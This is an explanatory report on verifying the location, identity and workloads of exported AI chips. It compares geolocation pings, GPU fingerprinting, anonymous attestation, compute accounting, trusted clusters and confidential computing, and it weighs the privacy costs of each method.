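| Ping | About 10 to 1,000 km | Network address; when the chip is online | Needs a network of secure landmarks |
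| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m | The exact building | Poor reception indoors; cheap to fake |
| Network mapping | About 50 to 500 m in cities | Internet provider; nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts | Relies on insecure public infrastructure |
| Video check | The room on camera | Layout, equipment, staff, open screens | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| On-site inspection | The individual rack | All that a camera shows, plus company records | Expensive; dummy equipment |

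Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, which is enough to identify the building, and that may be what an owner with an unannounced data centre most wants to hide. It is also easy to falsify, and IAPS says faking GPS can cost as little as $200. The European satellite system Galileo now offers authenticated signals, and the technical proposal suggests them as a supplement for sites near a border, where pings are too imprecise. The owner would have to install an antenna.

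Network mapping infers a device's location from nearby internet addresses, Wi-Fi routers or phone masts. Using Wi-Fi or phone signals typically requires an antenna on the chip itself. It also collects information about the networks of neighbours who are not party to the export licence.

An inspector can check by video, either watching through fixed cameras or directing an employee who carries a camera through the building. Avellar and Grunewald recommend giving unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack, because AI can now generate convincing live video. They would also have staff show the system's dashboards, which could display customers' names and current jobs unless someone hides these details first.

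On-site inspection is the most extensive check. Before the visit, the company would send the inspector its inventory, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of employees who will be present. The inspector would then compare serial numbers and take photographs for a BIS database. Inspectors can still be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels to deceive inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work.

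Another proposed method keeps the inspector out of the building. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace failed chips. A study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs found that about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. The inspector would learn little about the rest of the site, but the owner would have to hand over working hardware to a foreign government for a few days.

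Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as invasive, both kinds of video check and the return requests as relatively invasive, and the ping as not invasive. These ratings measure how much access the inspector needs, not how much the inspector learns. For example, they rate checks of export documents as not invasive, although those documents include contracts and invoices. They also rate fixed cameras as intrusive only during installation, which is hard to accept if the cameras then film the staff for months.

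Their suggestion to combine the methods makes more sense. Pings would cover every chip, and only an anomaly would lead to a video check or a visit. Most owners would never have an inspector in the building, as long as the pings don't produce too many false alarms.

### What CSET found

CSET compared five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which covers GPS, network mapping and pings. CSET judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings passed. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the others fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

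On this point CSET disagrees with Avellar and Grunewald, who rate random return requests as highly effective. The signed inventory that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence offers for audits also belongs to a category that failed, so on CSET's reasoning the tool's delay measurements would have to supply most of the evidence.

To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips physical inspections and pings would each detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This is a strong result, but the simulation covered only the factors its designers chose to vary. CSET still recommends physical inspections for following up leads, and would initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

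None of CSET's four criteria concerns what a method reveals about the owner. Pings happen to be the less intrusive of the two methods that passed, but a regulator who applied only these criteria would have no reason to prefer one landmark to twenty, or to delete the timings afterwards. A designer who wants to protect owners has to add a privacy requirement.

CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km), which is more than the distance from central Singapore to Johor Bahru in Malaysia. A ping could show that a chip near that border is not in China, but it might not show whether the chip is in Singapore or in Malaysia, where its licence may require it to be. A ping also cannot show who uses the chip, so the result would be the same if a Chinese company were renting GPUs in Johor. Avellar and Grunewald add that the check only works once someone has installed the chip and connected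 it to a network. It cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, which is when a shell company has its best opportunity to divert it. A mandate would therefore need a deadline for each chip's first reply.

Cost estimates have become less optimistic. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same report for a larger estimate of less than $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Spread over a million chips, the annual cost would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip. CSET's 2026 report calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, though none of the estimates includes the value of the information that owners give up.

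### Recognising a chip by its physical quirks

The ping identifies a chip by its device key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) worry that someone with physical access to the chip could extract that key. They propose recognising the chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing.

A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. Tee and Happel's program makes them race to add one to a shared counter and records the number each one reads. The order differs slightly from chip to chip, and the pattern over many rounds serves as a fingerprint. The inspector sends a seed, a number that determines which part of each processor runs and how long it waits. A new seed produces a new pattern, so an owner cannot store one answer and send it again. Before the chip is sold, the manufacturer would have to record its responses to many seeds.

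Tee and Happel tested this on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight runs per chip and seed as the reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified it correctly from a single run 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised that to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100.

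These are good results for a small test, but picking a chip out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of a large fleet. If the single-run error rate stayed the same, 10,000 chips would produce about 120 wrong answers each round. Tee and Happel also haven't yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use, or that nobody can imitate it.

Combining the fingerprint with a distance check is harder still, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varies by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km at fibre speed, which is more than the distance from Singapore to southern China. To keep the uncertainty below 600 km, the inspector would have to know the running time to within 6 milliseconds, or about 0.2 percent. Tee and Happel recognise that inconsistent running times could hide a move, but their experiment tested only identification.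 The inspector could take the fingerprint separately and time a short signed reply, but the distance check would then rely on the key again.

The fingerprint also creates a privacy risk that a key does not. A manufacturer can design a chip to use its key only for approved requests, and can replace the key's certificate. The fingerprint comes from physical differences between chips that nobody can replace, so a stable one would still identify a GPU after every resale. Keeping the inspector's seeds secret wouldn't prevent this, because anyone who can run the program can choose a seed and build a private set of records.

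Tee and Happel needed only an ordinary customer's access for their experiment, which they ran on GPUs from a commercial cloud provider. A customer who ran the same program over several months might recognise chips it had rented before, even if the provider had renamed the machines, and could begin to estimate how many chips the provider owns. The technique builds on a 2025 paper by Hohentanner and colleagues about privacy risks in WebGPU, which lets websites use a visitor's graphics processor.

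## Proving a chip's identity without tracking its owner

A timed reply shows that whatever holds a particular device key is near the landmark. To conclude that the licensed chip is there, the inspector also has to know how the key got into the chip, who vouches for the key and whether anyone could have copied it.

### From the factory to the signed reply

Attestation takes five steps:

1. At the factory, the chip generates two matching numbers: a secret device key, which should never leave the chip, and a public key, which anyone may see. Some factories write the secret in from outside, which is riskier because another computer has then held a copy.
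2. The manufacturer signs a certificate, a small file that links the public key to a genuine chip of a particular model.
3. After the sale, the inspector sends the chip a new random challenge, as in a location ping.
4. The chip hashes its firmware and signs the hash together with the challenge.
5. The inspector checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate and the chip's signature on the reply. The inspector then looks for the hash in a list of approved firmware versions, and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificate.

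A valid reply proves only that it came from something that knows the secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats protecting that key as the main security problem for location checks that rely on the chip. If smugglers extracted the key, an ordinary server in Malaysia could answer every challenge while the chip ran in China. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation secrets from widely used processors.

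Even a well-protected key creates a privacy problem, because the same public key accompanies every reply. Suppose a regulator checks a GPU in Johor, a bank renting the GPU checks it before uploading customer records, and a second-hand buyer checks it two years later. Each wants to know only whether the GPU is genuine, but if they compare records, they can link its export licence, one of its users and its resale.

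### Intel's serial number

In January 1999, Intel announced that every Pentium III, its next processor for personal computers, would have a unique serial number that software could read. Intel expected the number to make online shopping safer and help companies keep track of their computers. But the chip had no secret key to prove its number, so a dishonest program could report a false one. Since honest programs would report the same number every time, the scheme would have made owners' activity easy to link without adding much security.

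In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, the organization's Barry Steinhardt compared the chip's number to a Social Security number. The page also cites a newspaper's description of a machine that would "automatically pump out" its number whenever it was online. The number was sent only if a program read it and sent it, but owners had limited control over which programs did so.

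In *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, Gladman (1999) explained how a program could read the chip's serial number despite Intel's means of blocking access. Intel had included an instruction that blocked access to the number until the computer restarted, and recommended a utility that would run this instruction as Windows loaded. But Intel also recommended that the BIOS, the program that starts a PC, leave the number readable by default, so any installed program could arrange to read it before the utility ran. A BIOS setting could prevent this, but manufacturers did not have to offer one, and few owners would have known how to change it.

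Gladman objected that Intel had weighed the risks and benefits of serial numbers on owners' behalf instead of letting them decide for themselves. He did not object to serial numbers in principle.

Three privacy groups organised a boycott over the Pentium III's serial number, and their dispute with Intel soon turned to whether the number would be off by default. Jason Catlett of Junkbusters, one of the groups, said in CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) that Intel had promised to keep the number off even though only PC makers could decide that. Intel replied that every PC maker would have the utility that controlled the setting. Computerworld's *Pentium III serial number protest gains* reported that other organisations complained to the Federal Trade Commission, alleging unfair and deceptive trade practices.

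China went further. According to Cao's *The Wolf Has Come* (1999), published in the Chinese military's newspaper, the Ministry of Information Industry ordered domestic computer makers to disable the number. Government computers with the chip had to stay off the internet even with the number disabled. The Register's *China says no to Pentium III, chip IDs and Win98* (1999) quotes Chinese PC makers saying that the most reliable protection was "to use our own products". A switch to turn off the serial number could satisfy buyers who objected to the number itself, but not those who distrusted the company that had designed the switch.

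Intel left ID tracking numbers out of its next processor. An unnamed Intel source said the security gains could not make up for "the bad rep it would give us", according to *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000). Intel confirmed the decision a week later but denied that privacy was a factor (The Register, 2000). The source's account seems more likely, given the preceding year of boycotts and complaints. The new processor also lacked hardware support for digital certificates, which banks had wanted, so the backlash may have deprived users of a more useful security feature.

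### Trusted platform modules

Meanwhile, a consortium of computer companies, later called the Trusted Computing Group, was designing a separate security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM). Each TPM has one permanent key, the endorsement key, which works like the device key in an AI chip. mjg59 points out in *A short introduction to TPMs* that if this key signed replies directly, any websites that checked the same TPM could match their records of its user.

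The consortium's first remedy was a privacy certification authority, a third party that knows the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. The TPM creates a temporary key and sends it to the authority, which checks the endorsement key and certifies the temporary one. A website sees only the temporary key. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) points out that the authority has to be online for every transaction, and that a website that obtains the authority's records can still identify each TPM. The *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (Article 29 Working Party, 2004), by the European Union's data-protection regulators, also warned that a single certification authority could end up controlling huge amounts of data.

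In *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schoen (2003) worried more about control than tracking. Attestation could let a website or software company refuse to deal with anyone who ran software it disliked. Schoen objected that the design sometimes treated a computer's owner as "just another attacker", and wanted the owner's wishes to prevail over those of outsiders.

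Letting owners override attestation would defeat a monitoring mandate, because an owner could then make a diverted chip appear compliant. A regulator has to treat the owner as a possible adversary. Schoen's objection still matters for the list of approved firmware. If the rules let the manufacturer reject any version it likes, the manufacturer could use a smuggling check to keep customers from running a competitor's software.

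### How direct anonymous attestation works

*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) presents a scheme that removes the need for the privacy authority. It lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. The Trusted Computing Group adopted the scheme for TPMs.

An issuer, which could be the manufacturer or an independent body, first publishes a very large number n and three other numbers, R, S and Z. Only the issuer knows the two prime numbers whose product is n. The next three formulas are modulo n, meaning they keep only the remainder after division by n.

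To join the group, a chip picks a secret number f and sends the issuer a disguised version of it:

C = Rᶠ × Sᵃ

The random number a hides f. To make sure that C comes from a genuine chip, the issuer encrypts a random number so that only the holder of the chip's endorsement key can read it, and the chip proves that it did. The issuer then picks a prime number e and a random number b, and calculates the number A for which

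Aᵉ × C × Sᵇ = Z

Calculating A is practical only for someone who knows the prime factors of n. The chip adds a and b to get v, and now has a set of numbers that satisfies

Aᵉ × Rᶠ × Sᵛ = Z

A, e and v together are the issuer's signature on f, although the issuer has never seen f.

The chip could prove its membership by showing these numbers, but anyone who saw them twice would recognise the chip. Instead, for each reply, it disguises A by multiplying it by a new random power of S, adjusts v to match, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the remaining numbers.

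A simpler proof of the same kind shows how this is possible. Suppose a prover knows the secret x in y = gˣ, where g and y are public. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ. The inspector answers with a random number c, and the prover returns s = r − c × x. The inspector accepts if gˢ × yᶜ equals t, which it does for an honest prover because the terms with x cancel out. The inspector learns nothing about x from s, because r is random and the prover uses it only once. Someone who doesn't know x could pass only by guessing c before sending t. In direct anonymous attestation, the chip calculates c itself by hashing its own message with the inspector's challenge, so a single reply is enough.

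Each reply also contains a tag, calculated modulo another large prime:

N = ζᶠ

The base ζ comes from hashing a name that the inspector chooses, and the chip proves that the f in the tag is the one the issuer signed. If the inspector reuses a name, the chip must produce the same tag again. Under a new name the tag changes, and nobody can feasibly tell that the two tags came from the same chip. According to Camenisch, inspectors can control how much linking is possible by choosing how often to change the name, for example daily.

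The tag also lets inspectors revoke stolen keys. If someone extracts f from a chip and publishes it, inspectors add f to a blacklist, calculate ζᶠ for each entry and reject any reply whose tag matches. If a thief keeps f private, it won't be on the list, but an inspector may notice the same tag appearing suspiciously often.

These guarantees depend on correct proofs and on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard. *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen) identified a privacy flaw in the original version that an eavesdropper could exploit, and repaired it. *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited* (Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann, 2016) identified mistakes in the security proofs of later schemes. A regulator should choose a version that has survived this kind of scrutiny rather than commission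 its own.

The standard schemes also depend on the chip following the protocol. A manufacturer that wanted to track its customers could design a chip that hides its identity in numbers that are supposed to be random.

### Counting 1,000 chips without following them

Suppose a licence covers 1,000 chips in Malaysia and the regulator wants to count them every month. Before delivery, an independent issuer enrols each chip once by signing a secret for it, and includes the licence number in the signature, which the scheme allows. The issuer must refuse to sign a second secret for the same chip, or one chip could later be counted as two.

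On 1 January the regulator publishes a challenge and the name "Licence 47, January". Every chip sends a signed reply with its tag for that name. The regulator checks the proofs, discards duplicate tags and counts the rest. If an owner makes one chip reply twice to cover for a missing one, both replies have the same tag and count only once. Chips borrowed from another licence fail because their signatures contain a different number.

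On 1 February the name changes to "Licence 47, February", and all the tags change with it. For example, suppose two chips have the secrets 7 and 4, and tags are calculated modulo 23. If January's name gives the base 2 and February's gives the base 3, the chips' tags change from 13 and 16 to 2 and 12. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Camenisch suggests a modulus of 1,632 bits, which is nearly 500 digits long.

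The regulator doesn't have to trust a count made by the owner's server, and still doesn't learn which chips have moved between buildings, broken down or changed hands within the licence.

The rest of the message can undo this protection. If only one chip in the fleet runs an old firmware version, the firmware's hash identifies that chip every month, so the reply should state only that the version is on the approved list. The owner's server should also send all replies from one address, in random order. The server must reject any name that differs from the published one, because a regulator that reused January's name in February could match the two lists.

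The count alone doesn't show that the chips are in Malaysia. To show their location, each chip could use its anonymous signature to certify a temporary key, then use that key to sign that month's location pings.

### Finding the chip that did not reply

Suppose only 999 tags arrive in March. The regulator knows that a chip is missing but not which one. It cannot blacklist the chip, because that requires f, which is still inside it. If the chip later replies from Shenzhen, the regulator will see the licence number and can question the licence holder. But investigators who want to know which reseller or warehouse diverted the chip need a serial number to compare with packing lists, and the scheme is designed to hide that number. Brickell and colleagues describe the scheme as a group signature that nobody can open to identify the signer.

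A regulator could recover some of this information in three ways. The simplest is a roll call after a failed count, in which every chip would have to sign once with its permanent key. The regulator would then compare the replies with the licence to identify the missing chip. Earlier monthly reports would stay unlinkable. The rules would have to limit how often the regulator can do this, because a monthly roll call would amount to ordinary tracking.

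Each reply could also include the chip's identity in encrypted form. Camenisch describes how a user can prove that the encrypted identity matches the one in the certificate without revealing it. A third party holds the decryption key and uses it only when a court orders it to. Several parties could also each hold part of the key, so that none could open a reply alone. This would identify the chip in Shenzhen, but it doesn't help much with a chip that has stopped replying, because the parties would have to open the other 999 replies to see which chip was missing.

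The third option is to return to the privacy authority, which would certify a new temporary key for each chip every month. The regulator would count those keys. If one chip's key were missing, a court could order the authority to name only that chip. The table compares the options.

| Arrangement | Identifies a silent chip? | Identifies the chip behind a suspicious reply? | Who can follow honest chips? |
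|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent device key | Yes | Yes | Anyone who collects the replies |
| Anonymous monthly tags | No | No | Nobody from month to month |
| Monthly tags and roll calls | Yes | No | The regulator, between roll calls |
| Monthly tags and encrypted identity | Only by opening the other replies | Yes | Holders of the decryption key |
| Privacy authority | Yes | Yes | The authority, if it obtains the replies |

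For a first mandate, the privacy authority is probably the best choice if it is independent of the manufacturer and the regulator. The warning about concentrated data still applies, but an AI chip needs a new certificate only once a month, so the authority would hold far less data than one that certified a key for every website visit. It would know which chips had renewed their certificates but not where those chips were, unless it also ran the landmark servers.

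The regulator could learn a little more by keeping the same name for three months. It would see whether a tag disappeared in the second month, though not which chip the tag belonged to. The Article 29 Working Party gave the opposite advice for TPMs. It wanted random identifiers wherever possible and, where names are necessary, names that last as short a time as possible. A monthly count needs a name that lasts only for that count.

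### Who checks today's AI chips

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs do not offer this kind of anonymity, because each one attests with its own certificate. This includes the Hopper chips that Fleet Intelligence's attestation does not cover, which can still attest in confidential-computing mode.

Customers can check a chip through NVIDIA's service or run the company's published verification software themselves. But the software still relies on NVIDIA for the expected firmware values and for notices of revoked certificates. NVIDIA therefore makes the chip, certifies its key, decides which firmware is acceptable and usually reports whether the chip passes. A regulator could reduce this dependence by having an independent body run the check. That body would need NVIDIA's public key, the list of approved firmware hashes and regular revocation updates, but none of NVIDIA's secrets.

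Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state, regardless of who checks the replies. A pass from the service is good evidence of a chip's identity when the adversary is an ordinary smuggler, but weaker evidence when it is an intelligence agency with a laboratory.

Anonymous attestation has run on widely sold hardware, including TPMs and Intel processors with SGX, a feature that protects programs from the rest of the computer and used a variant of the method. Intel's newer server processors use ordinary certificates instead, which let data centres run their own checking service. Large buyers of computing evidently cared less about hiding which machine had replied than households did in 1999, but they may care more when the checks serve a foreign government.

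### Keys that outlast their mathematics

An AI chip may run for five years or more, and a second-hand buyer may keep it longer. In that time, someone may find a way to forge its signatures without touching the chip. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not name the algorithms. They say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics and which NIST designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

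If the signature algorithm behind a manufacturer's certificates were broken, anyone could forge certificates for chips that don't exist, and an attestation would no longer prove that a chip is genuine. A designer can prepare for this by letting each chip switch to a new algorithm. The chip would generate a new key pair and sign the new public key with its old private key, and the manufacturer would then issue a new certificate. This has to happen while the old algorithm is still secure, because afterwards a forger could fake the old key's signature and request a certificate too. A chip that is in a warehouse during the changeover would need a physical inspection before anyone could trust it again.

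The new algorithm may not last either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. A chip with HAWK permanently built into its circuits would have been out of date before it was sold, although the attack affected no production systems.

Direct anonymous attestation relies on older mathematics that a large quantum computer would break. Switching to a new algorithm would prevent future forgeries, but it would not protect the anonymity of replies that a regulator has already stored. Anyone who could calculate a chip's secret f from a stored tag could link all of that chip's past reports and, with the issuer's records, identify the chip. The regulator should therefore keep the signed monthly total and delete the tags soon after the count.

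NIST's post-quantum standards cover ordinary signatures but include no anonymous attestation scheme. A privacy authority needs only ordinary signatures, so it could switch to the new standards now, which is another reason to prefer it for chips that go on sale in the next few years.

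## Checking what a chip computed without revealing models or data

A genuine chip in the right country can still run a job that its licence or a treaty forbids. Checking for such jobs is harder than checking the chip's location, because the best evidence of what a chip computed is the material its users most want to keep secret.

### What the check must establish

The simplest workload rule is a limit on computing. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the limit can apply to total operations or to operations per second. An owner could stay under a per-second limit for a year and still train a large model, so limiting the total is usually more useful.

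Suppose that a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations. The 10,000 chips in the earlier training example have 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. At its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so a forbidden run would need at least

10²⁵ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

If the owner can show that permitted jobs and idle time took up more than 18.8 million chip-hours, too few hours remain for a violation. This method, called compute accounting, lets the owner leave about 13 percent of the fleet's time unexplained. But the unexplained hours from several sites or quarters could add up to a forbidden run, so a single allowance has to cover everything the owner controls.

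*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the task into four parts. The inspector must confirm that the declared jobs ran as the owner described them, that those jobs comply with the rules, that the known chips did no other large jobs, and that the owner has no hidden data centres. The last part depends on tracking chips. The other three are all necessary, because even a perfect check of the declared jobs is useless if the same chips can run an undeclared one.

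The check has to protect several secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) has the model. Training data may include personal records, and the code contains methods that competitors would like to copy. In a rented data centre, these secrets belong to the operator's customers, and the operator may have no access to them. A mandate that applies only to the operator would therefore produce little more than records of chip-hours and invoices. It would have to apply to large customers too in order to check the jobs they run.

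### Commit first, re-run later

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking training runs the way a tax authority checks accounts. The owner keeps detailed records, and the inspector examines a random sample. The method has five steps:

1. During training, the owner regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights, and records the code and data used between checkpoints.
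2. The owner commits to these records by giving the inspector their hashes, so that any later change would show.
3. Meanwhile, firmware on each chip occasionally hashes the weights in the chip's memory and logs the result.
4. The inspector picks segments of the run at random. A computer that both sides trust starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
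5. The inspector reads the logs of a random sample of chips and checks that the logged weights belong to a declared run.

The inspector must choose the segments only after receiving the hashes, or the owner could prepare honest records for those segments alone. The owner should also add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, so nobody can identify a customer by hashing a list of likely names.

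#### How many segments to check

Let p be the share of segments that are false. A random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − p. If the inspector makes n independent checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. For small p, an inspector who wants 95 percent confidence needs about 3/p checks, regardless of the total number of segments, so a long run needs no more checks than a short one.

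Large violations are easier to catch. To free 2.8 million of 21.6 million chip-hours by inventing segments, the owner in the example would have to falsify about 13 percent of the record, and 22 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching this. If the rule banned a certain kind of training data, the owner might need to falsify only one segment in 10,000, and 300 checks would have a 3 percent chance of finding it. The sampling rule therefore works well for a limit on computing, but poorly for a ban that can be broken by falsifying very few segments.

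The owner could also cheat without inventing a segment, by declaring that every segment took about 15 percent more chip-hours than it did. Each re-run would still produce the right weights, so to detect this the inspector has to compare the declared time with the time the work should take.

#### What re-running costs

If the owner saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, the 90-day run has 12,960 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes about 500,000 chip-hours, which costs $1 million at $2 an hour, compared with $43 million for the full run. Storage is a bigger burden. A checkpoint of a model with 500 billion parameters takes about 7 terabytes if each parameter needs 14 bytes, including the training algorithm's working values, so storing all of them would take about 91,000 terabytes. Hourly checkpoints would cut that to about 15,000 terabytes, but repeating 300 hour-long segments would cost $6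 million.

The re-run will rarely match the original exactly, because chips round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can vary, so small differences build up. An inspector must therefore accept approximate results to avoid rejecting honest owners, which makes some cheating possible. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might produce convincing records of training that never took place. For example, the owner might invent two checkpoints and then construct data that appear to lead from one to the other. Shavit did not solve this problem, and researchers are still working on further tests for such forgeries.

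The logs on the chips are the part of Shavit's method that could reveal an undeclared training run. But the firmware has to recognise which numbers in memory are a model's weights, and a chip's owner can make this harder by scrambling them.

Commitments take far less computation when an inspector is checking one answer from a finished model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals those along one path through the model. With the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zero-knowledge proof of the same calculation took 388 seconds. The method is less private, however, because each check shows the inspector some of the model's weights, and repeated checks could reveal more.

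### A sealed room with one answer

Re-running a segment exposes everything in it to the computer that re-runs it. Shavit therefore proposes a trusted cluster, as do Baker and colleagues. This is a small data centre that has no outside connection and is guarded by both sides. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspector supplies and operates the computers, so the owner cannot rig the result. The owner controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so the inspector cannot take the model away. Only an agreed message comes out, ideally a single bit that means "pass" or "fail".

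A yes-or-no answer reveals only one bit, but an inspector who can keep asking will learn more. Suppose the owner's largest run used between 0 and 10²⁶ operations. The inspector asks whether it used fewer than 5 × 10²⁵, then halves the remaining range with each further question. Ten answers narrow the total to a range about 10²³ operations wide, although the rule required only one comparison with the limit. In general, k yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities.

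Collecting pass-or-fail answers from tests is not a practical way to steal a large model. A model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, and a thousand answers would reveal almost none of them. But a thousand answers are more than enough to learn the model's size or whether a particular customer's files were in the training data. A dishonest inspector could also write a test whose result depends on a secret unrelated to the rule being checked.

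The owner can limit the damage by agreeing to the questions in advance and capping their number. The cluster should give one result for all 300 segments, since 300 separate results could carry 300 bits. It should also release that result at a fixed time, because how long the calculation takes can also reveal information. If the inspector's questions must stay secret so that the owner cannot prepare for them, Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could restrict what any test may do, for example by letting it run the model but not read individual weights.

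Building such a room requires no scientific breakthrough, but Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The cluster must also be large enough. One with 1,000 chips would need about three weeks to repeat the 300 ten-minute segments.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could do the same work without a separate building. It uses hardware features that keep data and programs hidden from a machine's operator while they are in use. The protected area, called an enclave, encrypts its memory with a temporary key that the operator cannot read. To check a training run, the parties would take these steps:

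1. The owner and the inspector agree on a program that trains the model, counts the operations and can release only a signed result.
2. The chip starts the program in an enclave and attests to a hash of all the software there.
3. Both parties compare the hash with that of the program they approved.
4. The owner sends the model, code and data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
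5. The program signs a certificate that links the finished model's hash to the number of operations, or only to the fact that the number was below the limit.

Attestation shows which program is running, but it doesn't make the program safe. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that an enclave does not by itself restrict network communication or writing to disk. If the approved program has a flaw that lets it send the weights to the inspector, the enclave will still run it. The same work describes how an operator could replay an older, valid record or show different records to different readers. By replaying a record, a dishonest owner could restore last month's operation count and erase a forbidden run. The inspector can prevent this by keeping the hash of the latest record and rejecting any record that doesn't build on it.

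#### A test with two sets of secrets

The most advanced public trial tested a finished model, not a training run. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Google did not want to hand over the model's weights. The evaluators, who included the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), did not want Google to see the prompts, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

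The researchers used one NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that also encrypts its memory. Each side checked the attestation before sending its secrets into the enclave. The model answered the prompts there, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the outputs. Trask and colleagues reported that the setup slowed computing by less than 5 percent. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. A 2024 pilot had tested only GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, on five questions, so the method has progressed quickly.

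Normally, the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave's protection. But in this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore had to place considerable trust in the company they were hiding their prompts from. They also could not inspect all the software, because replacing Google's proprietary code with open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, as a regulator might when dealing with a friendly company, but a rival state would not.

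*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that enclaves suit limited checks on a single GPU better than whole frontier training runs, at least until confidential computing works reliably across a cluster. Enclaves are also not yet a normal part of commercial AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's Gemini service did not offer customers attested enclaves, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference.

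The owner and the inspector must also trust the chipmaker and its firmware, and anyone who stole the attestation secrets could forge certificates with an ordinary computer. Even if the enclave works perfectly, the operator can still see how long the job takes and how much data passes through it. These weaknesses are acceptable for a domestic regulator with a few audits a year, and confidential computing is probably the most practical method available.

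### A guarantee processor beside the chip

The guarantee processor that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes for location checks would be separate from the AI chip and could also check workloads. It would sit between the chip and the outside world, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure as the chip. It could read everything that enters or leaves the chip, and some of what happens inside the chip. The paper calls the whole system a flexHEG.

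To check a compute limit, each guarantee processor would count its chip's operations on a job. When thousands of chips train one model, their guarantee processors would authenticate one another and add up the counts. They would then sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" (floating-point operations), without revealing the exact total. The inspector would not see the model, the data or the count for any single chip.

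The running total has to follow the model, because otherwise an owner could stop just below the limit, save the weights and continue training them as if they were a new model. The guarantee processors could prevent this by attaching the total to a hash of the weights. They could also encrypt the weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only another approved device could decrypt them. Encryption is much more restrictive, because it lets whoever sets the rules decide where the owner may use its own model.

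If someone tried to open the enclosure, a detector would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. An optional feature would also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

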